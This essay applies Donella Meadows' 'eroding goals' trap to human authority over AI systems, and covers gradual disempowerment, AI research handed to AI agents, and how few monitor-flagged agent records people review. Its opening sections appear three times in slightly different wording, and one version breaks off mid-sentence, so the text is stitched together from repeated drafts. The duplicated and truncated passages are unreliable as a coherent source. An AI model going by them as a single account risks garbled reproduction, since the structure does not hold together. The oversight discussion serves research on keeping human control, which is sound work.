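# Fixed and best-performance standards as a remedy for eroding goals, applied to human authority over AI-run systems

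## What is the drift to low performance, and what did Meadows say would stop it?

Drift to low performance is a pattern in which people lower a standard to match falling performance. The lower standard calls for less effort, so performance falls further and people lower the standard again. Donella Meadows (1941–2001), an American systems scientist and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), described the pattern under this name. It is also called "eroding goals", "drifting goals" and "the boiled frog syndrome". To stop it, Meadows proposed either keeping the standard fixed or setting it by the best performance achieved.

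Meadows' examples included dirty beaches, public schools and her own jogging. Some researchers have since raised a similar worry about artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that as companies and governments pass decisions to AI systems a few at a time, people could lose most of their influence without ever choosing to. If part of the problem is that people keep adjusting how much say they think they should have, a standard that doesn't adjust might help, and Meadows' remedies are two forms it could take.

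### The loop

Meadows explained the trap in an August 1991 newspaper column (Meadows, 1991) and more fully in three pages of her introductory book, *Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2009). She had already finished a draft of the book in 1993. It circulated informally for years, and Diana Wright edited it for publication after Meadows's death.

The book belongs to system dynamics, a school of modelling that developed around Jay Forrester at MIT. Its basic unit is the feedback loop, in which the level of something affects a decision or a physical process that in turn changes that level. A balancing loop pulls the level toward a goal. Meadows' example is a thermostat set to 18°C, which turns the furnace on when the room is colder than that and off when the gap has closed. A reinforcing loop pushes the level further in the direction it is already moving. The more soil washes away, for example,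 the fewer plants grow, so fewer roots hold the remaining soil and more of it washes away.

Drift to low performance starts as an ordinary balancing loop. A hospital's managers, for example, have a goal for the quality of its service. They compare the service with the goal and try to improve it if it falls short. If nothing interferes, this loop should keep quality roughly where they want it.

Meadows thought two things go wrong. First, the managers respond to performance as they perceive it, and they perceive it as worse than it is. She held that people believe bad news more readily than good, so they write off the best results as flukes and remember the worst. Second, the goal itself moves toward this perception, as people tell themselves that they are not doing much worse than last year, or that everybody else is having trouble too. The lower goal shrinks the gap between goal and performance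 although nothing has improved, so the managers do less to correct it. Performance then really does get worse, which lowers the perception and then the goal again. This reinforcing loop, whose rule Meadows gave as "the worse things get, the worse I'm going to let them get", overwhelms the balancing loop.

The drift is like people in a cooling room repeatedly turning the thermostat down to match the current temperature. The room would end up cold even though the furnace worked perfectly.

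The bias toward bad news is the less well supported half of this explanation. Meadows gives no evidence for it where she describes the loop, leaves it out of her column, and says in the book's summary box only that the trap is worse "especially if" the bias is present. So the loop doesn't depend on the bias, but it does need a standard that follows performance. In *Systems Archetypes at a Glance*, a short guide to recurring patterns of this kind, Kim says people can close a gap by corrective action or by lowering the goal. Lowering the goal is usually faster and has no immediate downside.

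Some of the examples in the column fit the loop better than others. Meadows' jogging target went from six miles to four, then two, then zero. She wrote that a federal deficit of $100 billion would once have been shameful enough to bring down an administration, but now one of over $300 billion hardly got a mention. The beach example is subtler, because people's demands weakened without any number dropping. Authorities had closed US ocean beaches or warned swimmers off them at least 1,400 times the previous summer, and someone had proposed a national standard for when to close a beach. Meadows took the proposal as a sign of drift, because people had once demanded beaches without sewage and were now asking for a uniform warning about it. Her story of a car repair shop that grew too fast and lost its quality is less convincing, since she doesn't mention anyone at the shop lowering a standard.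 All of these are illustrations, and she didn't test the loop against data in either text.

### Why slow decline goes unnoticed

Meadows' explanation is about memory. If performance plunged, people would react. If it slides slowly enough, they forget how good things used to be, or stop believing it. This is where the frog comes in: put into hot water it jumps out, but in water that heats up gradually it stays until it boils. (Meadows said she didn't know whether the story was true.)

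When new people replace old ones, a goal can erode without anyone forgetting how things used to be. According to McGill University's account of an essay by Daniel Pauly, fishers see the stock decline over their careers and then retire, and the next generation takes the reduced stock as normal because it has never seen anything else. Pauly called this the shifting baselines syndrome. Each generation measures change from a new baseline, or reference point.

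*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how people perceive gradual trends. The researchers showed 799 people the history of a fictional town with a lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures over eighty years, and the other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The trend was equally strong in both graphs, but people who saw the freeze record rated the impact of climate change higher, at 7.5 out of 10 against 6.6. The difference appeared again with records from real lakes. In a further experiment, neither record contained a sudden shift, but 73% of people who saw the freeze record thought they saw one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. This may explain the higher ratings.

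This bears on Meadows' remedies because a fixed standard turns a slow decline into a yearly record of whether performance met the standard. But I would not rely too heavily on the result.

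## What is the drift to low performance, and what did Meadows say would stop it?

Drift to low performance is a pattern in which people lower a standard to match falling performance. The lower standard calls for less effort, so performance falls further and people lower the standard again. Donella Meadows (1941–2001), an American systems scientist and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), used this name for the pattern, which is also called "eroding goals", "drifting goals" and "the boiled frog syndrome". To stop it, she proposed either keeping the standard fixed or setting it by the best performance achieved.

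Her examples included dirty beaches, public schools and her own jogging. Companies and governments are now passing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems a few at a time, and some researchers fear a similar drift, in which people could lose most of their influence without ever having chosen to. If part of the problem is that people keep adjusting how much say they think they should have, a standard that doesn't adjust might help, and Meadows' remedies are two forms it could take.

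### The loop

Meadows (1991) explained the trap in a newspaper column that August, and Meadows (2009) explained it more fully in three pages of an introductory book, *Thinking in Systems*. Although the book came out later, she had finished a draft in 1993. It circulated informally for years, and Diana Wright edited it for publication after Meadows's death.

The book belongs to system dynamics, a school of modelling that developed around Jay Forrester at MIT. Its basic unit is the feedback loop, in which the level of something affects a decision or physical process that in turn changes that level. A balancing loop pulls the level toward a goal. In Meadows' example, a thermostat set to 18°C turns the furnace on when the room is colder than that and off when the room reaches that temperature. A reinforcing loop pushes the level further in the direction it is already moving. For example, as soil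 washes away, fewer plants grow, so fewer roots hold the remaining soil and more of it washes away.

Drift to low performance starts as an ordinary balancing loop. The managers of a hospital, for example, have a goal for the quality of its service. They compare the service with the goal and act to improve it if it falls short. If nothing interferes, this should keep quality roughly where they want it.

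Meadows thought two things go wrong. First, managers respond to the performance they perceive, which may differ from actual performance, and people believe bad news more readily than good. They dismiss the best results as flukes and remember the worst, so they think things are worse than they are. Second, they let the goal fall toward this perception, telling themselves that they are not doing much worse than last year, or that everybody else is having trouble too. The lower goal narrows the gap between goal and performance without any improvement, so managers do less to correct it. Performance then does get worse, which lowers the perception and then the goal again. This reinforcing loop overwhelms the balancing one, and Meadows gave its rule as "the worse things get, the worse I'm going to let them get".

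The drift to low performance is as if people in a cooling room kept turning the thermostat down to match the thermometer. The room would end up cold even though the furnace worked perfectly.

The bias toward bad news is the less well supported half of this account. Meadows gives no evidence for it where she describes the loop, leaves it out of her column, and in the book's summary box treats it as something that makes the trap worse. So the loop doesn't depend on the bias, but it does need a standard that follows performance. Kim writes in *Systems Archetypes at a Glance*, a short guide to recurring patterns of this kind, that people can close a gap either by taking corrective action or by lowering the goal. Lowering the goal is usually faster and has no immediate drawback.

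Some of the examples in the column fit the loop better than others. Meadows' jogging target went from six miles to four, then two, then zero. She wrote that a federal deficit of $100 billion would once have been shameful enough to bring down an administration, and that a deficit of over $300 billion now hardly got a mention. The beach example is subtler, because the demand became weaker without any number dropping. Authorities had closed US ocean beaches or warned swimmers off them at least 1,400 times the previous summer, and there was a proposal for a national standard on when to close a beach. Meadows took the proposal as a sign of drift, because people had once demanded beaches without sewage and were now asking for a uniform warning about it. Her story of a car repair shop that grew too fast and lost its quality is less convincing, since she doesn't mention anyone at the shop lowering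 a standard. All of these are illustrations, and she didn't test the loop against data in either text.

### Why slow decline goes unnoticed

Meadows' explanation is about memory. If performance plunged, people would react. If it slides slowly enough, they forget how good things used to be, or stop believing it. This is where the frog comes in: put into hot water it jumps out, but in water that heats up gradually it stays until it boils. (Meadows said she didn't know whether the story was true.)

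Standards can also slip without anyone forgetting them, when new people replace the old. According to McGill University's account of an essay by Daniel Pauly, fishers see the stock decline over their careers and then retire, and the next generation takes the reduced stock as normal because it has never seen anything else. Pauly called this the shifting baselines syndrome, where a baseline is the reference point for measuring change.

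In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested how people perceive gradual trends. They showed 799 people the history of a fictional town with a lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures over eighty years, and the other saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs, but people who saw the yes-or-no record rated the impact of climate change higher, at 7.5 out of 10 against 6.6. The difference appeared again with records from real lakes. A further experiment suggested a reason. Of those who saw a freeze record, 73% thought it contained a sudden shift, against 56% of those who saw temperatures, though neither kind of record contained one.

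This bears on Meadows' remedies because a fixed standard turns a slow decline into a yes-or-no record of whether performance met the standard each year. The result is limited evidence for them, though, because the participants saw all eighty years at once, which people living through a slow decline cannot do, and they gave ratings without having to correct anything.

### The two remedies

The first remedy in the book is a fixed standard. Meadows says to "keep standards absolute, regardless of performance". For example, a hospital with a maximum waiting time would keep that limit through a bad year and count the year as a failure.

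Meadows' second remedy is to make goals "sensitive to the best performances of the past" and to treat the worst results as temporary setbacks. In its strict form, this is a best-performance standard, which rises with each new record and never falls after a bad year. "Sensitive to" could also cover an average of several good years, but the strict form is the clearest version of what she had in mind. Both remedies replace a standard that people reset according to recent performance, their own or someone else's.

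Meadows preferred the second remedy, setting goals by best performance, and calls it "even better" in the box that closes her account. She preferred it because it keeps the structure of the trap but reverses its direction, so that good results make people work harder for better ones. In the column, she gives the two remedies slightly different roles. Holding goals absolute interrupts the drift, and to turn it around "set your sights by your best performance, not your worst". A jogger can easily follow that advice, but a hospital or a government would have to decide whose best performance counts and over what period.

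It also leaves open who sets the standard and what stops people from changing it. Both texts give the remedies only a few sentences. Meadows is much more practical elsewhere in the same chapter. On the tragedy of the commons, where users exhaust a shared resource, she compares exhortation, private ownership and regulation, and she says that regulators need expertise, effective deterrents and the good of the whole community at heart. She offers nothing comparable for eroding goals. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals*, an article on the same pattern, does suggest taking the standard from outside the system, for example from what customers require. The column ends by urging the public to wake up and insist on standards. At the end of the book, Meadows concedes that people can learn from systems thinking to keep standards absolute, but that they have to do it themselves.

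This advice is in tension with another of her principles. In the last chapter she warns against governing a changing system with a "static, unbending policy", and praises the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, because its signatories could revise the schedule for phasing out chemicals as they learned more, which they did three years later by tightening it. The two are compatible if the goal stays fixed while the means change, or if the goal changes only in response to new knowledge about the danger and never because people are failing to meet it. Meadows doesn't spell this out, and in practice it may be hard to tell whether new knowledge is the reason for changing a goal or an excuse.

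### From performance to human authority

The book mentions AI only once, in a list of human creations that also includes Gothic cathedrals and Persian carpets. Meadows did not apply her remedies to the authority people hold over AI systems, so doing that extends her work and needs its own argument.

The argument starts from gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI rather than a single takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that institutions serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI that can do this work more cheaply removes that need, and with it much of people's leverage. Competition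 encourages the handovers, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from other states. The loss of influence can therefore happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seizing control.

Whether a handover matters depends on what people can still do afterwards. Human decision authority here means people's power to make, change or stop a decision that an AI system makes or prepares. This authority is nominal if people have the formal right to decide, and effective if they have demonstrated that they can change the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which politicians have nominal authority without effective authority. They still pass the laws, but rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

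Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew a similar distinction in economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, they separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and modelled how someone can keep the right but lose the control. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, which is sensible as long as their interests overlap somewhat, because choosing blindly could easily turn out worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose he is informed 80% of the time. He then gets his way in 8% of decisions if she is informed 90% of the time, and in 72% if she is informed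 10% of the time. Her formal right to overrule him is the same in both cases. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift control to the subordinate, and AI systems that work fast and in large numbers produce plenty of both.

The trap might apply to all this because people tend to judge each handover against the last one. If an AI system already drafts the decisions, letting it approve the routine ones looks like a small step, and once it approves those, the remaining human checks look slow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)

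## What is the drift to low performance, and what did Meadows say would stop it?

Drift to low performance is a pattern in which people lower a standard to match falling performance. They then make less effort because the standard is lower, so performance falls further and they lower the standard again. Donella Meadows (1941–2001), an American systems scientist and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), described the pattern under this name, but it is also called "eroding goals", "drifting goals" and "the boiled frog syndrome". Meadows proposed stopping the drift by keeping the standard fixed or by setting it according to the best performance achieved.

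Meadows' examples included dirty beaches, public schools and her own jogging. Some researchers have since raised a similar worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments are passing decisions to AI systems a few at a time, and people could lose most of their influence this way without choosing to. If part of the problem is that people keep adjusting their idea of how much say they ought to have, a standard that doesn't adjust might help. Meadows' remedies are two forms such a standard could take.

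### The loop

Meadows (1991) explained the trap in a newspaper column that August, and Meadows (2009) explained it more fully in three pages of the introductory book *Thinking in Systems*. Although the book came out in 2009, she had finished a draft in 1993. It circulated informally for years, and Diana Wright edited it for publication after Meadows's death.

The book belongs to system dynamics, a school of modelling that grew up around Jay Forrester at MIT. The basic unit of these models is the feedback loop, a chain of causes in which the level of something affects a decision or physical process that in turn changes that level. A balancing loop pulls the level toward a goal. In Meadows' example, a thermostat set to 18°C turns the furnace on when the room is colder than that and off when the room reaches it. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change already under way. As soil washes away, for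 example, fewer plants grow, so fewer roots hold the remaining soil and more of it washes away.

Drift to low performance starts out as an ordinary balancing loop. For example, a hospital's managers compare the quality of its service with their goal and try to improve it if it falls short. On its own, this loop should keep quality roughly where they want it.

Meadows thought two things go wrong. First, managers respond to the performance they perceive, which may differ from the actual one, and she held that people believe bad news more readily than good. They dismiss the best results as flukes and remember the worst, so they think things are worse than they are. Second, they lower the goal toward this perception, telling themselves that they are not doing much worse than last year, or that everybody else is having trouble too. The lower goal narrows the gap between goal and performance although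 nothing has improved, so managers do less to correct it. Performance then really does get worse, which lowers the perception and then the goal again. This reinforcing loop, whose rule Meadows gave as "the worse things get, the worse I'm going to let them get", has overwhelmed the balancing one.

The drift to low performance is like people in a cooling room who keep turning the thermostat down to whatever the thermometer shows. The room would end up cold even though the furnace worked perfectly.

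The bias toward bad news is the less well-supported half of this explanation. Meadows gives no evidence for it where she describes the loop, her column leaves it out, and in the book's summary box she treats it as something that makes the trap worse. So the loop doesn't depend on the bias, but it does need a standard that follows performance. In *Systems Archetypes at a Glance*, a short guide to recurring patterns of this kind, Kim writes that people can close the gap between goal and performance by taking corrective action or by lowering the goal. Lowering the goal is usually faster and has no immediate drawback.

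Some of the examples in the column fit the loop better than others. Meadows' jogging target went from six miles to four, then two, then zero. She wrote that a federal deficit of $100 billion would once have been shameful enough to bring down an administration, but that a deficit of over $300 billion now hardly got a mention. The drift is subtler in her beach example, where a weaker kind of demand replaced a stronger one but no number dropped. Authorities had closed US ocean beaches or warned swimmers off them at least 1,400 times the previous summer, and there was a proposal for a national standard on when to close a beach. Meadows took the proposal as a sign of drift, because people had once demanded beaches without sewage and were now asking for a uniform warning about it. Her story of a car repair shop that grew too fast and lost its quality is less convincing, since she doesn't mention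 anyone at the shop lowering a standard. All of these are illustrations, and she didn't test the loop against data in either text.

### Why slow decline goes unnoticed

Meadows' explanation is about memory. If performance plunged, people would react. If it slides slowly enough, they forget how good things used to be, or stop believing it. This is where the frog comes in: put into hot water it jumps out, but in water that heats up gradually it stays until it boils. (Meadows said she didn't know whether the story was true.)

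When new people replace the old, standards can slip without anyone forgetting the past. According to McGill University's account of an essay by Daniel Pauly, fishers see the stock decline over their careers and then retire, and the next generation takes the reduced stock as normal because it has never seen anything else. Pauly called this the shifting baselines syndrome, in which each generation measures change from a new reference point, or baseline.

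In 2025 Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested how people perceive gradual trends. They showed 799 people the history of a fictional town with a lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures over eighty years, and the other saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The trend was equally strong in both graphs, but people who saw the yes-or-no record rated the impact of climate change higher, at 7.5 out of 10 against 6.6. The difference appeared again with records from real lakes. A further experiment suggested a reason. Neither kind of record contained a sudden shift, but 73% of those who saw a freeze record thought it did, against 56% of those who saw temperatures.

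This result bears on Meadows' remedies because a fixed standard turns a slow decline into a yes-or-no record of whether performance met it each year. The result is limited, though, because the participants could see all eighty years, unlike people living through a slow decline, and they gave ratings without having to correct anything.

### The two remedies

The first remedy in the book is a fixed standard, one kept "absolute, regardless of performance". A hospital with a maximum waiting time would keep that limit through a bad year and count the year as a failure.

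The second remedy is to make goals "sensitive to the best performances of the past" and to treat the worst results as temporary setbacks. Strictly applied, this gives a best-performance standard, which rises with each new record and never falls. Meadows' wording is looser ("sensitive to" could cover an average of several good years), but the strict version is probably the clearest form of what she had in mind. Both remedies replace a moving standard, which people reset according to recent performance, their own or someone else's.

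Meadows preferred the second remedy, setting goals by best performance, because it keeps the structure of the trap but reverses its direction, so that good results make people work harder for better ones. She introduces it as "even better" in the box that closes her account. In the column, the two remedies have slightly different purposes. Holding goals absolute interrupts the drift, and to reverse it, you "set your sights by your best performance, not your worst". This advice is clear enough for a jogger, but for a hospital or a government it leaves open whose best performance counts, and over what period.

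It also leaves open who sets the standard and what stops people from changing it. Both texts state the remedies in only a few sentences. Meadows is much more practical elsewhere in the same chapter, when she discusses the tragedy of the commons, where users exhaust a resource they share. She compares exhortation, private ownership and regulation, and says that regulators need expertise, effective means of deterrence and the good of the whole community at heart. She offers nothing comparable for eroding goals. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals*, an article on the same pattern, at least suggests looking for a standard outside the system, for example in what customers require. The column ends by urging the public to wake up and insist on standards. Near the end of the book, Meadows concedes that systems thinking can tell people to keep standards absolute but cannot do it for them.

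This advice is in tension with another of Meadows's principles. In the last chapter she warns against governing a changing system with a "static, unbending policy". She praises the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, because its signatories had to revisit the schedule for phasing out chemicals as they learned more. They tightened the schedule three years later. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the goal stays fixed while the means change, or if the goal changes only in response to new knowledge about the danger and never because people are failing to meet it. Meadows doesn't say this explicitly, and in practice it may be hard to tell new knowledge from an excuse.

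### From performance to human authority

Meadows was not writing about AI. Her book mentions AI programs once, in a list of human creations that also includes Gothic cathedrals and Persian carpets. Applying her remedies to human authority over AI systems extends her work and needs its own argument.

The argument starts from gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, with no single takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) developed the idea. It argues that institutions serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI that can do this work more cheaply removes that need, and with it much of people's leverage. Competition encourages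 the handovers even if nobody intends the outcome, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from other states.

Whether a handover matters depends on what people can still do afterwards. Human decision authority is people's power to make, change or stop a decision that an AI system makes or prepares. Nominal authority is the formal right to decide, and effective authority is the demonstrated ability to change the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which the two diverge because politicians still pass the laws but rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

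Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew a similar distinction in economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, they separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and modelled how someone can keep the first while losing the second. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, since choosing blindly could easily turn out worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose he is informed 80% of the time. A superior who is informed 90% of the time leaves him 8% of the decisions, and one who is informed 10% of the time leaves him 72%. Her formal right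 to overrule him is the same in both cases. Approving his proposals is sensible given what she knows, as long as their interests overlap somewhat. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift control to the subordinate, and AI systems that work fast and in large numbers create plenty of both.

The trap might apply here because people can easily judge each handover against the last one. If an AI system already drafts the decisions, letting it approve the routine ones looks like a small step, and once it approves those, the remaining human checks look slow. Each step can be reasonable even though together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out about delegation in general. An outside reference point would help, but Kulveit and colleagues note that many of these systems don't have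 one. Without it, the existing arrangement becomes the baseline.

AI companies are an advanced case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, traces how developers are passing AI research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. At Anthropic, a major developer, the share of this work that AI leads rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. AI leads a task when agents complete most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. People still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but they review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of agent activity that automated monitors flag each week. Anthropic has also reported that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human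 input. Such waiting can shift the baseline for human involvement, because the more of the process AI runs, the more each remaining human step seems to delay it.

These numbers show a fast handover, but they don't show that anyone has lowered a standard. The leading companies have said openly that they want to automate AI research, so reaching that goal wouldn't mean they had let it slip. Meadows' trap applies to people who would have refused the end state if someone had offered it to them all at once, and it is unclear how many of those now handing over decisions would have refused.

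The analogy is loose in other places too. In Meadows' cases performance gets worse, and somebody could in principle notice. When AI takes over decisions, the work may well get better while human authority shrinks, so there may be no bad results to prompt a correction. People can also delegate decisions without losing authority, as long as they can take those decisions back. And much of the pressure comes from outside the loop. A fixed standard would keep a firm's own goal from slipping, but the firm would still have to compete with others that had no such standard. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps for a similar reason, which is that the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices.

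## How do a fixed standard and a best-performance standard change the outcome?

Even without competitors, a standard's effect depends on how people respond when they miss it. A small model is enough to compare Meadows' two remedies with the trap of eroding goals. Its numbers are invented, so they are useful only for this comparison.

### Three rules in one model

Call an institution's performance P and its standard G, and start both at 100. In every period managers make up a share k of the shortfall, G − P, while a steady pressure such as rising demand or ageing equipment takes away an amount d. Each period, performance therefore changes by

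k(G − P) − d

Let k be 0.25 and d be 2. At first there is no shortfall, so nobody corrects anything and performance drops to 98. In the next period managers recover a quarter of the 2-point shortfall and the pressure lowers performance by another 2, which leaves 96.5.

Under a fixed standard, G stays at 100 and the shortfall grows until the correction it prompts equals the pressure. That happens when k(G − P) = d, so the shortfall settles at d/k, or 8 points, and performance at 92. After ten periods, performance is within half a point of that level. The fixed standard stops the decline but doesn't return performance to 100. Managers are still making corrections at that point, because in this model the shortfall is what makes them act. Meadows makes the same point in her column, where she advises maintaining the tension between how things are and how one wants them to be.

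Managers could avoid the shortfall by planning for the pressure. They could aim for 108 to get 100, or estimate the coming loss and add that amount to their effort. Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, build such an estimate into a more elaborate simulation, and performance there reaches a fixed goal. In the small model, a perfect estimate would prevent any gap, so even a moving standard would stay at 100. The standard therefore drifts only when people haven't planned for the pressure or can't fully offset it.

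If the standard can move, G falls by a(G − P) each period, with a = 0.1. People then close a quarter of the gap each period by improving performance and a tenth by lowering the standard. The gap settles at d/(k + a), or about 5.7. At that gap, improvement adds only 1.43 to performance each period while pressure removes 2, so performance and the standard both keep falling by about 0.57 a period. By period 50, the standard is near 73 and performance is near 67.

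The institution in decline reports the smaller gap, 5.7 points against 8, so someone who compared two hospitals by how far each fell short of its own target would wrongly favor the declining one. The comparison becomes more misleading the faster people lower the standard. With a = 0.25, the gap is only 4 points, but the standard and performance both fall by a full point every period.

Under a moving standard, temporary pressure also causes a permanent loss of performance. If the pressure stops after ten periods, performance climbs back to 100 under a fixed standard but only to about 94 under a moving one, because by then the standard has fallen to that level and nobody sees anything left to correct.

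A best-performance standard sets G at the highest P measured so far. In the cases above it gives the same results as the fixed standard, because performance starts at 100 and never exceeds it, so the record stays at 100. Correction closes only part of a gap, so it can't raise performance above the standard. Something else has to break the record, such as a better method, an easy year or a measurement error. Suppose performance has settled at 92 and one measurement then comes out at 104. The standard becomes 104, and performance climbs to 96, again 8 points short.

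Meadows hoped this remedy would reverse the trap, but in the model no reversal begins until a good result arrives from outside the loop. That result can come from luck alone. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, a result will be at least 8 points too high in about 2.3% of periods, or once in 44. Noisy measurement would therefore slowly raise the standard even in an institution that had learned nothing, and because the standard never falls, those increases would be permanent.

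This does no harm in the model because of a simplifying assumption that holding performance at 96 takes no more effort than holding it at 92. Barlas and Yasarcan instead let losses grow with the level of performance, up to a limit. That seems more realistic for cases such as a highly trained staff that has to keep its skills current. Maintaining the standard then takes more effort after each new record, and people who foresee this have a reason to hold back.

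*Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, in The Systems Thinker, describes "soaring" goals, which people raise every time they meet them, as in quality-improvement programmes. Raising the goal reopens the gap and prompts another round of improvement. The new goal can be higher than the best past performance, so it can rise without a new record. But people have to meet the current goal before they raise it, and in the small model they stay 8 points short. Soaring goals suit an institution with effort to spare or methods that are still improving, but one that is struggling to maintain its performance may never reach the point of raising its goal.

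So far, managers could always increase their effort as the gap widened. Suppose they lack the staff or money to correct more than 1.5 points a period, while the pressure still lowers performance by 2. Performance then falls under every rule. (Barlas and Yasarcan set the maximum loss below the maximum improvement because otherwise nobody could reach the goal.) After fifty periods without any lucky records, the rules compare as follows.

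| Situation | Fixed or best-performance standard | Moving standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady pressure | Performance 92, gap 8 | Performance 67, gap 5.7 |
| Pressure for ten periods only | Performance 100, no gap | Performance 94, no gap |
| Steady pressure, correction limited to 1.5 | Performance 71, gap 29 | Performance 67, gap 5.7 |

In the last case the fixed standard has saved only about 4 points of performance. Its main benefit is that it makes the loss visible. The gap is 29 points and still growing, and someone with the power to add staff or money might respond to it. A steady gap of 5.7 points would not show that a third of the original performance had been lost.

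### Evidence from two firms

Temporary pressure also did permanent damage in a real organisation. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) modelled how a consumer-lending centre of a large British retail bank delivered its service, and fitted the model to the centre using statistical estimates, interviews, observation and archival records. When demand temporarily exceeded what the staff could handle, how they divided their effort, worked overtime and adjusted their idea of good quality combined to lower service standards permanently.

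Oliva and Sterman's study is better evidence for the trap than Meadows' examples, because they fitted the decision rules to records of an actual workplace. It is weaker evidence for the remedies, because they studied only one centre and did not compare it with a similar centre that had a fixed standard. Any estimate of what a fixed standard would have achieved there therefore depends on the model being right.

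A benefits office or an immigration service could plausibly suffer the same erosion, since its caseload also surges and its staff decide how much time a case deserves. The erosion is probably worse there, because people who need a residence permit can't take their business elsewhere. A bank that serves its borrowers badly loses revenue, which gives its managers a warning, though a late one.

Bagodi and Mahanty (2021), in *Drifting the goals archetype*, come closer to testing a remedy. They used system dynamics to simulate a decision at a firm in India's motorcycle and scooter industry. Managers who took corrective action other than lowering the goal did better in the long run than those who lowered it, even when current performance was below what they wanted. Bagodi and Mahanty conclude that managers should keep the long-term goal.

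That agrees with the small model but adds little independent support. A simulation in which gaps prompt improvement will tend to favour keeping the gap open, so the result depends on whether real managers respond to gaps that way and have the means to do so. A manufacturer can invest in better service if it expects to earn the money back, whereas a public agency may have to ask a legislature for the money and wait a year for the answer. If the legislature refuses, the last row of the table applies.

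### What people do with a goal they keep missing

In the small model, people never get discouraged, so a gap of 29 points prompts at least as much effort as a gap of 6. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments to test what happens with real people. Participants ran a simulated start-up airline for ten years, making quarterly decisions about aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and the range of services. The task is hard because an airline that buys aircraft faster than it can train staff gives poor service, loses passengers and may go bankrupt.

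The researchers had first asked other people to play the game and do their best. They used the median profit from these trial runs as a moderate goal and the 90th percentile as a stretch goal, one that few people can reach. The stretch goal resembles a best-performance standard, except that it came from other people's best results and not the participants' own. Both goals were also fixed standards, since neither changed during the experiment, so the groups differed mainly in how high their standard was.

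In one experiment, researchers divided 134 managers on an executive MBA course into 50 teams and analysed the results of 39. The moderate goal was a total profit of $60 million, and the stretch goal was $315 million. In the other experiment, 59 students worked alone towards goals of $144 million or $820 million, with bonuses for reaching them. Everyone was supposed to play three times, and the researchers compared results from the third round.

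Only 19% of the teams and 13% of the students with stretch goals reached them or came close. Stretch goals did not significantly raise average or median profit in either experiment. Among the managers, the median team with a stretch goal made $6 million, compared with over $100 million for the median team with a moderate goal, but profits varied so much that even this difference was not statistically significant. The median student made $185 million with the stretch goal and $138 million with the moderate one.

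Stretch goals clearly widened the spread of the students' profits. The standard deviation was $527 million under stretch goals and $115 million under moderate ones. The best fifth of the stretch group averaged about $953 million, and everyone else in that group averaged about $120 million. This could explain why stretch goals have such a good reputation, since people tend to write books about the top performers. The journal publisher's summary, INFORMS's *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance*, overstates the harm. The experiments found a riskier outcome for the typical participant, but no reliable drop in average profit.

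It is harder to say how many people gave up on the goal, because the researchers inferred this from behaviour and questionnaires. *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance*, an earlier conference paper on the student experiment, divides the 30 students with stretch goals into three groups: 13% met the goal, 23% went bankrupt and 64% did neither. According to the paper, this last group abandoned growth strategies, and with them any chance of reaching the goal. So roughly two thirds gave up on it in practice, though some may still have wanted to reach it. With moderate goals, 41% met the goal and 17% went bankrupt.

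The questionnaires point the same way. Before the first round both groups were about equally committed to their goals. Before the third, commitment averaged 4.0 out of 10 in the stretch group and 6.1 in the moderate group, and people who had missed their goal by more were less committed to it. To estimate what the students were really aiming for, Gary and colleagues used a formula that goes back to Jay Forrester:

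aspiration = C × official goal + (1 − C) × past performance

Here C is commitment, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this estimate, students with stretch goals were aiming for an average of $438 million, 47% below their official goal, and those with moderate goals were aiming 18% below theirs.

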